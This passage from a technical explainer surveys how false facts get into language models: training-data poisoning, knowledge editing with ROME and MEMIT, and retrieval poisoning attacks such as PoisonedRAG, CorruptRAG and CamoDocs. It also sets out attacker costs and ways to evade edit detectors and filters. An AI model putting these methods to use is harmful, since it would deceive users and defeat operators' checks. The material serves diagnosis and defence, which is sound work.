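Alber and colleagues came closer to testing that in *Nature Medicine* (2025). According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. The model's harmful content rose by 4.8%, even though the training data also included plenty of accurate medical research from PubMed. The 2,000 generated articles used as poison cost about $5 to produce. NYU Langone, the researchers' own institution, reports that standard tests of medical language models failed to detect the poisoning. But the 4.8% covers harmful content in general, and an attacker who wants a particular false answer needs a more specific effect.

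Experiments that plant specific facts suggest that 250 documents would be too few to produce a belief reliably. In the SDF experiments by Slocum and colleagues, most false beliefs emerged after 1 to 5 million tokens, compared with 420,000 for Souly's trigger. For plausible claims, far fewer distinct documents were enough if they were repeated more often. Sutradhar and Roger planted 40 false facts in Qwen3-8B. The belief rate was 8% with one document per fact and 28% with 100, but only 32% with 500.

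Those researchers also had an advantage over an attacker on the web, because they trained an existing model on a concentrated set of documents and tested it afterwards. An attacker's comments would be scattered through months of pretraining on other subjects, and post-training would follow.

### What survives post-training

Zhang and colleagues post-trained their poisoned models with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate good answers, and then with direct preference optimization, which trains it to favour the better of two answers. After both stages, the poisoned models still favoured the planted product or false claim more often than unpoisoned models did. Their 7-billion-weight model stated that Texas is slightly smaller than California and gave a false area for each.

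The same study found that a poisoning rate of 0.001% was enough for an effect to survive post-training, but it tested that rate only with an attack that makes the model output gibberish after a trigger. All the evidence that false beliefs survived comes from the 0.1% rate. A backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive, even at 0.1%, so persistence depends on what the attacker plants.

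In Graf's later experiment, much less of the effect survived, especially in larger models. They used only supervised fine-tuning, on examples of safe behaviour and general chat. The table gives the increase over an unpoisoned model before and after this stage, and the fraction that remained:

| Model size | Increase at 0.1% poison, before → after | Left at 0.1% | Left at 0.01% | Left at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
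| 65 million | 18.6 → 7.4 points | 40% | 58% | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 → 5.6 points | 28% | 33% | 66% |
| 260 million | 19.6 → 4.9 points | 25% | 19% | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 → 0.9 points | 4% | 15% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 → 2.6 points | 14% | 18% | 21% |

At the highest dose, the fraction left fell from 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in the two largest. The smaller doses left up to 21% in the largest model, but these fractions are uncertain because they are ratios of small numbers. In the 1.3-billion-weight model, all three doses left an increase of only 2.3 to 3.3 points.

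The format of the planted text also mattered. The results above come from text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily recognize. Text without speaker labels was almost as effective before fine-tuning, with an increase of 18.2 points in the largest model, but after fine-tuning that model was 0.3 points below the unpoisoned one. Text labelled as a question and an answer still produced an increase of 2.2 points after fine-tuning, but in the rewriting test that format survived in only about a third of documents. An ordinary sentence with a false date resembles the unlabelled text, so it is somewhat reassuring that the unlabelled text's effect did not survive fine-tuning in the largest model.

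The effect may not keep shrinking as models grow. Graf's largest model had 1.3 billion weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues found surviving beliefs in models with up to 7 billion and saw no clear relation between size and vulnerability for these claims. The studies differed in their fine-tuning data, the wording of the poison and how the amount of training text changed with model size. Neither tested a model close to the size of today's leading assistants.

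More training on unrelated text may not help either. Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned Qwen models for another 2,048 steps on text that left out the targeted countries. Afterward, 146 of 165 answers began with a false capital, up from 121. Clean training did weaken Souly's language-switching backdoor, but how quickly depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples. An operator who continues training a model on this year's news shouldn't expect that to remove the false bridge date.

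### The attacker's bill

How many pages an attacker has to reach depends mainly on how much text a false claim requires, which is still uncertain. These estimates use HalfLife's rates for comments:

| Amount needed in the training set | Comments to post | Pages to try if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents, enough for Souly's trigger | 6,300 | 190,000 |
| 2,000 documents, the low end for SDF | 51,000 | 1.5 million |
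| 1 million tokens, as in Alber's experiment, in 50-token comments | 510,000 | 15 million |

The first two rows are probably too low for a false claim, because they count a short comment as a full document. The last row treats all tokens as equally useful, which nobody has shown. An attacker could publish pages on their own site instead of using comment sections, but HalfLife's estimates don't cover how often such pages would pass the filters.

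Half a million short comments would cost around $125 to generate at the price Alber and colleagues paid, about $5 per million tokens. Posting them would probably cost more, since the attacker needs automation, accounts on many sites and a way past moderators. Graf and colleagues judge that automated commenting could reach this volume for the 250-document target, but they don't estimate the cost.

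The attacker also has to wait, and HalfLife contains no term for time. A comment posted after a developer's crawl can't affect the model trained on that crawl. Collection alone took nearly a year for one of the image datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, and pretraining, post-training and release come after that. The attacker can't find out whether the false date entered the model's weights until the model is available.

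The inclusion rate is a further risk. If each attempt succeeded or failed independently, 190,000 attempts would place about 250 documents in the training set, give or take 16. In practice, attempts often succeed or fail together because one developer applies the same software to every page. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers strip out comments before training, or give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. A developer who stripped out every comment would reduce the 250 documents to none.

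Graf and colleagues also expect poisoning to be easier in languages with little text online, where the same number of comments makes up a larger share of the available training text. If the town's residents speak such a language, a few hundred comments might outnumber everything else written about their bridge.

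## False facts written directly into weights by editing

Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can insert a false fact by changing them directly, whereas an attacker who posts comments has to hope the text gets into someone else's training run. Researchers developed this technique, called knowledge editing, to correct outdated facts, such as the name of a head of government, without the expense of retraining, but it works for false statements too. Edited models are also good test cases for diagnosis. The person who made the edit knows which weights changed and when, so researchers can check whether a detection method finds the change, whereas nobody knows exactly which weights hold a false fact learned from poisoned text.

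### Causal tracing

The best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), came out of an attempt to find where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They split each fact into a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in the city of) and an object (Seattle). Their procedure, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

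- **Clean run:** the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save its activations.
- **Corrupted run:** the researchers add random noise to the subject's tokens, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
- **Restored run:** the noise stays, but the researchers put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token. If "Seattle" becomes more probable again, that activation carried information about the fact.

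Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one activation in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss. Most of this effect came from the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's name.

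### The rank-one update

An MLP ends in a matrix, *W*, that converts one list of numbers into another. ROME treats this matrix as a memory. The input list, called a key, represents a subject, and the output list, called a value, encodes what the model has stored about that subject. To change the bridge's date, the editor needs a new matrix *W*′ that returns a new value *v*\* for the bridge's key *k*\* and changes the values for other keys as little as possible.

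The editor finds *k*\* by running the model on short texts that end with the bridge's name and averaging the inputs to *W*. The editor then optimizes *v*\* to make "1931" as probable as possible, with a penalty for changing how the model completes "The bridge is a".

The formula for *W*′ comes from least squares. Let the columns of *K* be the keys already in the memory and the columns of *V* their values. If training left *W* at the point that minimizes the total error ‖*WK* − *V*‖², then

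*WKK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ

The edited matrix should minimize the same error while meeting the condition *W*′*k*\* = *v*\*. Imposing the condition with a Lagrange multiplier, Λ, gives

*W*′*KK*ᵀ = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second, and writing *C* for *KK*ᵀ, leaves (*W*′ − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*\*ᵀ. Since *C* is symmetric, this becomes

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Putting this back into the condition *W*′*k*\* = *v*\* determines Λ:

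Λ = (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ*k*\*)

The numerator is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the matrix currently returns. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, so it has rank one. Nobody can list the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 activations on Wikipedia text. The inverse of *C* reduces the change along directions that many other keys use.

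A two-dimensional case shows what happens to other subjects. Let *C* and *W* be the identity matrix, with *k*\* = (1, 0) and *v*\* = (0, 1). The old matrix returns (1, 0) for *k*\*, so the gap is (−1, 1). The denominator is 1, so Λ is also (−1, 1). The new matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1), orthogonal to it | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
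| (0.6, 0.8), overlapping with it | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The overlapping key's value changes by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 0.6 times the change for the edited key. If the overlapping key represents another bridge in the same town, the edit may also change the model's answer for that bridge's date.

ROME changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to many facts with a method called MEMIT, which uses the update

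Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here *K*₁ contains the keys of all the new facts, *R* contains the gaps between wanted and current values, and *C*₀ represents the old keys, as *C* does in ROME. MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones, so it doesn't force every new value exactly, and it divides the change among several layers. When MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the false answer became more probable than the true one in 98.9% of cases, compared with 50.2% when ROME made the same edits one after another.

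### How far an edit spreads

An edit should change the answers to differently worded questions about the bridge, but not the answers about other bridges. The table combines both papers' results on GPT-J. The first two columns give the share of cases in which the false answer was more probable than the true one. The last gives the share in which the true answer was still more probable for a similar, unedited subject.

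| Edit | Original wording | Paraphrases | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer, one fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Like the sign of ΔLL, these scores only compare two candidate answers. In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) instead counted the answers that edited models gave. They used ROME to plant everyday falsehoods, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", in Llama-3-8B. The model gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions, 70% of reworded ones and 72% of a third set, which tested implications such as other names for the subject ("What do immunizations contain?"). For falsehoods full of specialist terms, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination", the scores were 52%, 47% and 29%.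 The drop on the third set appeared in all five models tested. A visitor who calls the bridge by an old nickname might therefore get the right date from an edited model.

Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. Changing the bridge's date may not change the model's answer when someone asks what the town opened in 1931.

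Edited models give mixed results on questions that take several steps of reasoning. After a ROME edit moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that its surroundings included Loch Lomond, which combines the false location with real geography. But this is only one example, and AlphaEdit generalized weakly in tests by Slocum and colleagues. They had broken each false story into many one-sentence edits, which often inserted one consequence of a claim without the rest. An edited model might give 1931 as the bridge's opening year but still calculate its age from 1913. Such a mismatch is only weak evidence of editing, because Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap in models trained on repetitive false sentences.

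### Side effects

A single edit barely changes a model's general test scores. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant one piece of misinformation in Llama-3-8B, the model's accuracy fell from 62.4% to 61.1% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and from 35.8% to 35.2% on NaturalQuestions, a general-knowledge test. Edits that corrected errors changed the scores by similar amounts, so these tests can't distinguish a malicious edit from a helpful one.

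More specific tests do find damage. When Chen and colleagues used ROME to plant one biased sentence about gender in Llama-3-8B, the model also gave more biased answers about race, religion and sexual orientation. An edit can also make a model describe the edited subject as a different kind of thing. After Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to attribute the video game *Sonic Drift 2* to Microsoft, the model described the game as a standard for Microsoft Office.

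The damage grows when someone makes many edits in sequence. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers used MEMIT to make a long series of edits to GPT-J. Later edits increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts and erased some earlier edits. ROME erased almost three times as many earlier edits as MEMIT. An attacker who wants to change one date would make far too few edits to leave this kind of evidence.

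### Tracing a fact doesn't show where to edit it

If causal tracing finds where a model stores 1913, that seems the natural place to write 1931, and the natural place to look for tampering. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the idea on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They traced each fact, edited it at nine different layers and measured success with a rewrite score:

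(*p*_after − *p*_before) / (1 − *p*_before)

Here *p* is the probability of the false answer. If an edit raises the probability of 1931 from 0.05 to 0.81, the score is 0.76 / 0.95 = 0.8.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, facts with a stronger trace were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13). ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last. Meng and colleagues had originally compared averages over many facts, and the middle layers did well on both tracing and editing. Hase and colleagues did not find this agreement when they looked at individual facts.

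Their explanation is that information builds up from layer to layer, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has stored in others. Causal tracing may still show correctly where a model recalls a fact. But tracing the bridge's true date to layer 17 gives an investigator no reason to expect the false date there, because the edit could be in almost any layer.

### What the attacker needs

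The attacker needs write access to the weights and a way to get other people to use the altered copy. Anyone can get write access to an open model by downloading it. If the developer keeps the model private, the attacker would have to be an insider or break into the developer's systems.

Editing takes very little compute. A ROME edit to GPT-2 XL takes about two seconds on one professional graphics card. Meng and colleagues needed about seven and a half hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, or less than three seconds per fact. The attacker doesn't need a corpus of false documents and can test the edited model before releasing it.

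Getting people to adopt the altered model is harder. An attacker can upload it to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face and present it as an improved version. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports that uploading takes one line of code and that the site doesn't validate or test the model first. The French company Mithril Security demonstrated this approach in 2023 with PoisonGPT. The company used ROME to make GPT-J name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon, then uploaded the model under the original developer's name, EleutherAI, with one letter missing.

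A cryptographic hash would expose a changed copy of a known checkpoint. It wouldn't help with a model released as a new version, because a genuine new version would also have different weights. An edited model misinforms only the people who use that copy, while a poisoned web page could enter several companies' training sets.

### Detecting an edited fact

Youssef and colleagues tested whether a classifier can tell an edited fact from one learned in pretraining. They edited GPT-J and GPT-2 XL with facts from the datasets zsRE (questions and answers) and CounterFact (false statements). They used ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, the last two of which train a second network to compute the weight changes. They attempted 1,000 edits for each of the 16 combinations of model, dataset and editing method, and kept those that also changed the answer to a paraphrased prompt.

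For each fact, the classifier received the activations in the model's last layer at the end of the prompt and the 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. It learned from 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged facts that were edited with the share of edited facts that it flagged.

| Editing method | GPT-J, zsRE | GPT-J, CounterFact | GPT-2 XL, zsRE | GPT-2 XL, CounterFact |
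|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 | 96.6 | 92.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 | 72.5 | 53.6 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 | 70.4 | 67.7 |
| No edits (control) | 48.0 | 46.2 | 49.8 | 49.6 |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they make a model unusually confident, raising the probabilities of edited facts well above those of ordinary ones. MALMEN raises them only slightly, and MEND also raises the probabilities of unedited facts. Using probabilities alone sometimes worked better than combining them with the other kind of information. For MEND edits to GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, the score was 73.0 with probabilities alone and 53.6 with both.

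An investigator rarely has known edits to the suspect model on which to train a classifier. Youssef and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on edits to the original models and tested them on instruction-tuned versions of the same models, with almost no loss of accuracy. When they also switched datasets, the scores for ROME stayed between 82.7 and 90.8, but some scores for MALMEN fell sharply, in one case to 6.8. In every test, the researchers knew which editing method to look for.

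Even at its best, the classifier would be hard to use for a broad search. On ROME edits to GPT-J with zsRE, it caught 97.4% of edits, and 98.6% of the facts it flagged were edits. If edits made up half of the test facts, as the scores for the control suggest, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of unedited facts. An operator who screened 10,000 facts for a single edit would get around 140 false alarms. The classifier is more useful when a visitor's complaint has already identified the bridge as the subject to check.

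### Reading and reversing an edit from the weights

An operator who still has the original checkpoint can compare it with the edited one, see which matrices changed and go back to the clean version. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces EditScope, a method for operators who have only the edited weights. It recovers the planted answer without needing the subject or the question.

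To train EditScope, the researchers made 600 edited versions of one matrix and trained other weights in the model to output each planted answer when its matrix was in place. The prompt was always the same five meaningless tokens, so the answer had to come from the matrix. On new ROME edits, EditScope named the planted answer 99.4% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96.5% in Llama-3-8B and 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B. In the bridge example, it would return 1931 but not the bridge's name. A separate classifier for the relation did worse, picking the right one of 30 relations 26.6% of the time in Llama-3-8B, compared with about 3% for guessing.

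To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-one pieces ordered by size. A ROME edit is itself a rank-one matrix, and often a large one, so they removed the largest pieces and kept the rest. They then checked whether the model's next token matched what it had produced before the edit:

| Model, edited with ROME | Pieces removed | Original output restored | Planted answer remained |
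|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

Removing the planted answer was easier than restoring the original one. After repair, some models gave neither answer. GPT-2 XL, for example, originally placed a highway in Georgia, then in Venezuela after the edit, and in Mexico after the repair. The repair did not measurably harm Llama-3-8B's performance on six standard language tests.

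The same procedure can also show whether someone has edited a matrix. Youssef and colleagues removed between 0 and 15 pieces and counted how many different continuations GPT-J gave for ordinary Wikipedia text. The count averaged 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. The difference was smaller in Llama-3-8B, where the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

These methods work less well on edits that leave a fainter mark. On MEMIT edits, EditScope's accuracy was 91.2% in Qwen2.5-7B but 66.2% in Mistral-7B. On edits made with AlphaEdit, which limits changes to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, its accuracy was below 3%, so an attacker who knows about these detectors can choose AlphaEdit. Reversing AlphaEdit edits in Llama-3-8B required removing 2,162 pieces and restored the original output only 64% of the time.

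### Would an edit detector catch a belief learned from documents?

None of these studies tested false facts learned from poisoned training data. Youssef and colleagues excluded facts planted by fine-tuning and counted everything learned in pretraining as unedited. By that definition, a false date that GPT-J had learned from a poisoned web page would count as unedited, and a perfect detector would not flag it.

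There are also technical reasons to expect failure. EditScope and the reversal method rely on finding a large change in a few known matrices, but pretraining adjusts all the weights in many small steps, mixing a planted claim's contribution with everything else the model learns. The AlphaEdit results suggest how badly such methods perform when a change doesn't stand out. The probability-based classifier might do better if heavy repetition had made the model overconfident about 1931, but it might then also flag true facts repeated just as often in the training data.

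Youssef and colleagues suggest looking for unauthorized changes to the model if their classifier flags a false answer as an edit, and examining the pretraining data if it doesn't. A flag is useful evidence when the false alarm rate is low, as it was for ROME, but the absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. The version that used both kinds of information missed 48% of MEND edits to GPT-2 XL with CounterFact, so an operator who cleared the checkpoint because nothing was flagged could spend weeks searching the training data for a page that isn't there.

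## How planted documents change answers at retrieval time

Planting a page in a search index doesn't change the model's weights, so a tool that looks for weight edits can't detect the attack. The page affects an answer only if, when someone asks the targeted question, the retriever includes it among the *k* passages it gives the model, and the model then uses the page's claim rather than the other passages or the knowledge stored in its weights. Zou and colleagues, who developed the PoisonedRAG attack, call these the retrieval condition and the generation condition.

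For a single planted page, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(in top *k*) × P(adopted | in top *k*)

Suppose *k* is 5 and the planted page reaches the top five for 80% of the ways visitors phrase the question. Suppose also that the model answers 1931 in 48% of those cases, which is what Zou and colleagues measured on one dataset when one of the five retrieved texts was false. The attack then succeeds 0.80 × 0.48 = 38% of the time. Perfect ranking would raise that only to 48%. A page that convinced the model 99% of the time would raise it to 79%, with no change in ranking. (The formula assumes that the model would never answer 1931 without the page, which is reasonable for an arbitrary wrong date.)

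To change answers reliably, planted texts must both rank high enough to be retrieved and make the false claim. Zou and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Texts that matched each question but made no claim filled the top five results and produced the false answer only 3% of the time. Texts that made the false claim but were not written to rank highly took about half of the top five places and succeeded 69% of the time. Texts that combined the two succeeded 97% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles, the plain false claims ranked well and succeeded every time. An ordinary sentence with the wrong opening year might likewise rank well just because it is about the bridge.

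### Five texts in a collection of millions

PoisonedRAG assumes an attacker who can add texts to the collection but can't read it or query the model. In the black-box setting, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the retriever's weights, as anyone would if the operator used a public one, and can tune each text to score higher. Zou and colleagues planted five texts for each of 100 questions per dataset, with *k* set to 5. These are the results with Google's PaLM 2 as the model:

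| Dataset | Texts in the collection | Success, black-box | Success, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | 97% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | 99% | 94% |
| MS-MARCO (web searches) | 8.8 million | 91% | 90% |

Access to the retriever hardly helped, because the planted texts already ranked high enough without it. The size of the collection also made little difference. In a test on 21 million Wikipedia passages, black-box attacks succeeded 94–100% of the time. Only pages about the same bridge can push a planted page down the ranking, because passages about other subjects score too low, however many there are.

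These figures count an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the output, which sometimes overstates the success rate. When asked who wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera*, GPT-4 named John Williams "in an alternate universe" and then gave the real composer, Andrew Lloyd Webber, but the attack still counted as successful. When people judged the answers on Natural Questions instead, GPT-4's black-box success rate fell from 97% to 92%, while PaLM 2's rose from 97% to 98%.

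The attack was less effective against an agent that chose its own searches, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three datasets. One likely reason is that the attacker wrote the texts to match the user's question, while the agent searched with different words. An agent that turns "When did the bridge open?" into a search for the town's engineering records may not fetch the planted page.

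### How five texts crowd out the rest

With five planted texts and five places, the model may see nothing else. On Natural Questions, 96% of the texts that reached the model in the black-box attack were planted. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five retrieved texts were false:

| False texts among the five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
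| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When several pages are planted, the chance of success is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each number of planted pages reaches the top five. If three false pages about the bridge reach the top five for half of the wordings of the question, and all five do for the other half, the chance of success at the Natural Questions rates is 0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.92, or 92%.

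If the model followed a simple majority of the retrieved texts, the first two rows would show 0%, yet one false text against four others won about half the time. The other four often don't answer the question. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the top five texts for 50 Natural Questions queries in a system with no planted texts, in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Most queries had fewer than three relevant texts, and few had four or more. A planted page about the bridge might therefore compete with the archive's page, a newspaper item and three passages that don't mention the opening.

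Retrieving more passages (a larger *k*) weakens the attack if the number of planted texts stays the same. If the system retrieves 20 passages and the attacker has planted five, at least 15 come from other people. Zou and colleagues found that the attack succeeded less often as *k* rose above the number of planted texts.

### One document per question

Later attacks are designed to work with one document, which is easier to plant and less conspicuous than five. A single document can't fill the top five search results, so it has to be more persuasive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' CorruptRAG attack presents the correct answer as outdated and the false one as its replacement. An honest page that gives 1913 then looks like one of the outdated sources that the planted page describes, which helps the attack. One version uses a fixed template, while in the other a language model rewrites the text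 as ordinary prose so that it can also affect related questions.

Dividing the success rate by the share of questions for which the planted text reached the top five gives a rough adoption rate. This table does so for Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini and one planted text per question:

| Planted text | Reached the top five | False answer given | Implied adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned only to rank | 100% | 2% | 2% |
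| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed form | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 98% | 95% | 97% |

CorruptRAG outperformed PoisonedRAG almost entirely by meeting the generation condition more often, because PoisonedRAG's text was already among the top five retrieved passages almost every time. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed similar at every setting from 5 to 30 retrieved passages.

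*One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AuthChain, an attack aimed at questions that link several facts, such as who was mayor when the bridge opened. A genuine passage may cover only one of those facts. The planted document covers and connects them all, which helps it rank highly and makes it look more complete than other passages. It also cites an official-sounding institution and a recent date, to counter the model's tendency to rely on what is already in its weights. Across six models, AuthChain's average success rate was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions.

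ToxicRAG, from September 2026, uses a document with a made-up account of how the answer changed. The document mentions the old answer, describes invented events that overturned it and includes a claim that several authorities now agree on the new one. For the bridge, it might describe newly discovered records that moved the opening from 1913 to 1931. Lu and colleagues tested ToxicRAG and the earlier attacks on four small models, limiting each attack to one document. The table compares those results with the figures from each attack's original paper. The exception is the first figure for PoisonedRAG, which comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues because Zou's main tests used five texts.

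| Attack, one document per question | Success in earlier tests | Success in Lu and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 52–83% | 22–46% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed form | 84–98% | 28–58% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 85–97% | 55–77% |
| AuthChain | 78–87% (dataset averages) | 53–83% |
| ToxicRAG | – | 61–91% |

Every earlier attack did worse in the new tests, which used different models, a different retriever and different scoring. A language model judged whether each answer adopted the false claim, which is stricter than searching the answer for a name. A success rate for one of these attacks therefore means little without the test conditions.

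ToxicRAG's figures also need caution because Lu and colleagues searched only small samples of each collection. For Natural Questions, the index held 115–127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so almost half of it was false. On MS-MARCO, with 9,139 genuine passages, the success rate was only 61–63%. Planted documents also reached the top five less often there, with at least one appearing for only 66% of the questions. The model must therefore have adopted the false claim in more than nine out of ten cases where a planted document appeared.

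The results also varied between runs. With Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, ToxicRAG succeeded 88% of the time in the main experiment but 71% under the same settings in a later comparison of retrievers. That 17-point gap is larger than ToxicRAG's 5–9 point lead over the next best attack on the dataset, so the ranking of the two is uncertain.

### Documents disguised against filters

Many planted texts closely match the target question so that they rank highly, and a filter can look for that. They also tend to resemble one another, so their embeddings cluster tightly. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that avoids both signs. Each planted document combines false material with harmless text on the same subject, and the attacker changes some words in the harmless part to spread out the documents' embeddings. The attack used ten documents per question, less than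 0.04% of each collection.

Jung and colleagues ran CamoDocs and older attacks against seven defences. This table gives the average success rate across the seven, followed by the rate against the most effective one, with Qwen3-8B as the model:

| Attack | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, ten documents | 45.6% / 7.9% | 46.0% / 7.3% | 45.4% / 10.2% |
| CorruptRAG, one document | 47.7% / 4.1% | 34.1% / 4.0% | 31.5% / 8.3% |
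| CamoDocs, ten documents | 62.9% / 23.4% | 35.4% / 10.9% | 25.0% / 19.4% |

CamoDocs was the hardest attack to stop completely, but it had the highest average success rate only on HotpotQA. PoisonedRAG had a higher average on the other two datasets, even though it was much easier to filter. This is likely because CamoDocs texts avoid repeating the question, which makes them less similar to it and so less likely to be retrieved. When Jung and colleagues added the question to the CamoDocs texts, average success on Natural Questions rose from 35.4% to 49.4%, but a filter that checked for the question cut it to 6.1%.

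The disguise also makes the text strange to read. CamoDocs documents for HotpotQA had an average GPT-2 perplexity of about 400, compared with 33 for AuthChain's. A person who opened the page would probably notice something wrong, even if the software didn't.

Newer commercial models were vulnerable too. On HotpotQA, CamoDocs succeeded an average of 61.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 55.1% against Claude Haiku 4.5. The choice of model made a bigger difference for CorruptRAG, which succeeded 82.4% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 48.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5 in a system protected only by a second ranking pass.

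### True documents that take one side

An attacker can also influence an answer without planting a false statement. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied 210 questions on 42 controversial topics, adding documents that made accurate points for only one side. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents and, after settling their disagreements, judged that each took the intended side and that its sources supported it.

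The researchers scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposal in the question, 0 if it was neutral and −1 if it opposed it. Excluding refusals, the average score is the share of supporting answers minus the share of opposing ones. The first column of the table gives the planted documents' average share of the pro-and-con material on each topic. The model was Claude Opus 4.8.

| Planted share | Planted documents per topic | Score after planting "pro" documents | Score after planting "con" documents |
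|---|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 2 | +0.115 | −0.129 |
| 11.9% | 4 | +0.230 | −0.197 |
| 14.4% | 5 | +0.297 | −0.234 |
| 18.9% | 7 | +0.373 | −0.325 |

At the highest share of planted documents, the model's scores with documents for and against the proposal were 0.70 apart. Comparing the two scores removes any existing lean in the model or the original documents, since it would affect both alike. Four other models' scores also moved in the planted direction at that share, although Gemma-4-31B's moved only slightly when the documents were against the proposal (−0.095).

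Accurate documents can also bias an assistant's answers if they are selected to favour one side. For example, if someone publishes seven accurate pages in favour of demolishing a bridge, an assistant may start to recommend demolition. The pages don't meet the definition of a planted claim, because nothing in them is false. They still matter for diagnosis, because an operator who checks them one at a time will find no error when the bias lies in the selection.

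### Planted pages on the live web

All of these experiments started with the attacker's documents already in the index. On the open web, a crawler first has to find the page and a search engine has to rank it. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain describes a test of this from February 2026. He spent about 20 minutes writing an article for his own website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing an imaginary championship in South Dakota.

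According to the newsletter The Donut (2026), ChatGPT and Google's Gemini were repeating the ranking as fact within 24 hours, although Anthropic's Claude reportedly was not fooled. A later article about traffic police with a talent for hula-hooping also worked.

Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026) covers the same episode, but the speed suggests retrieval rather than training. An assistant that repeats a page the day after publication almost certainly found it through search, because new text takes months to reach a released model's weights. Similarly, if a six-month-old model began giving the false date a day after the page went online, the operator does not need to search the training data for that page.

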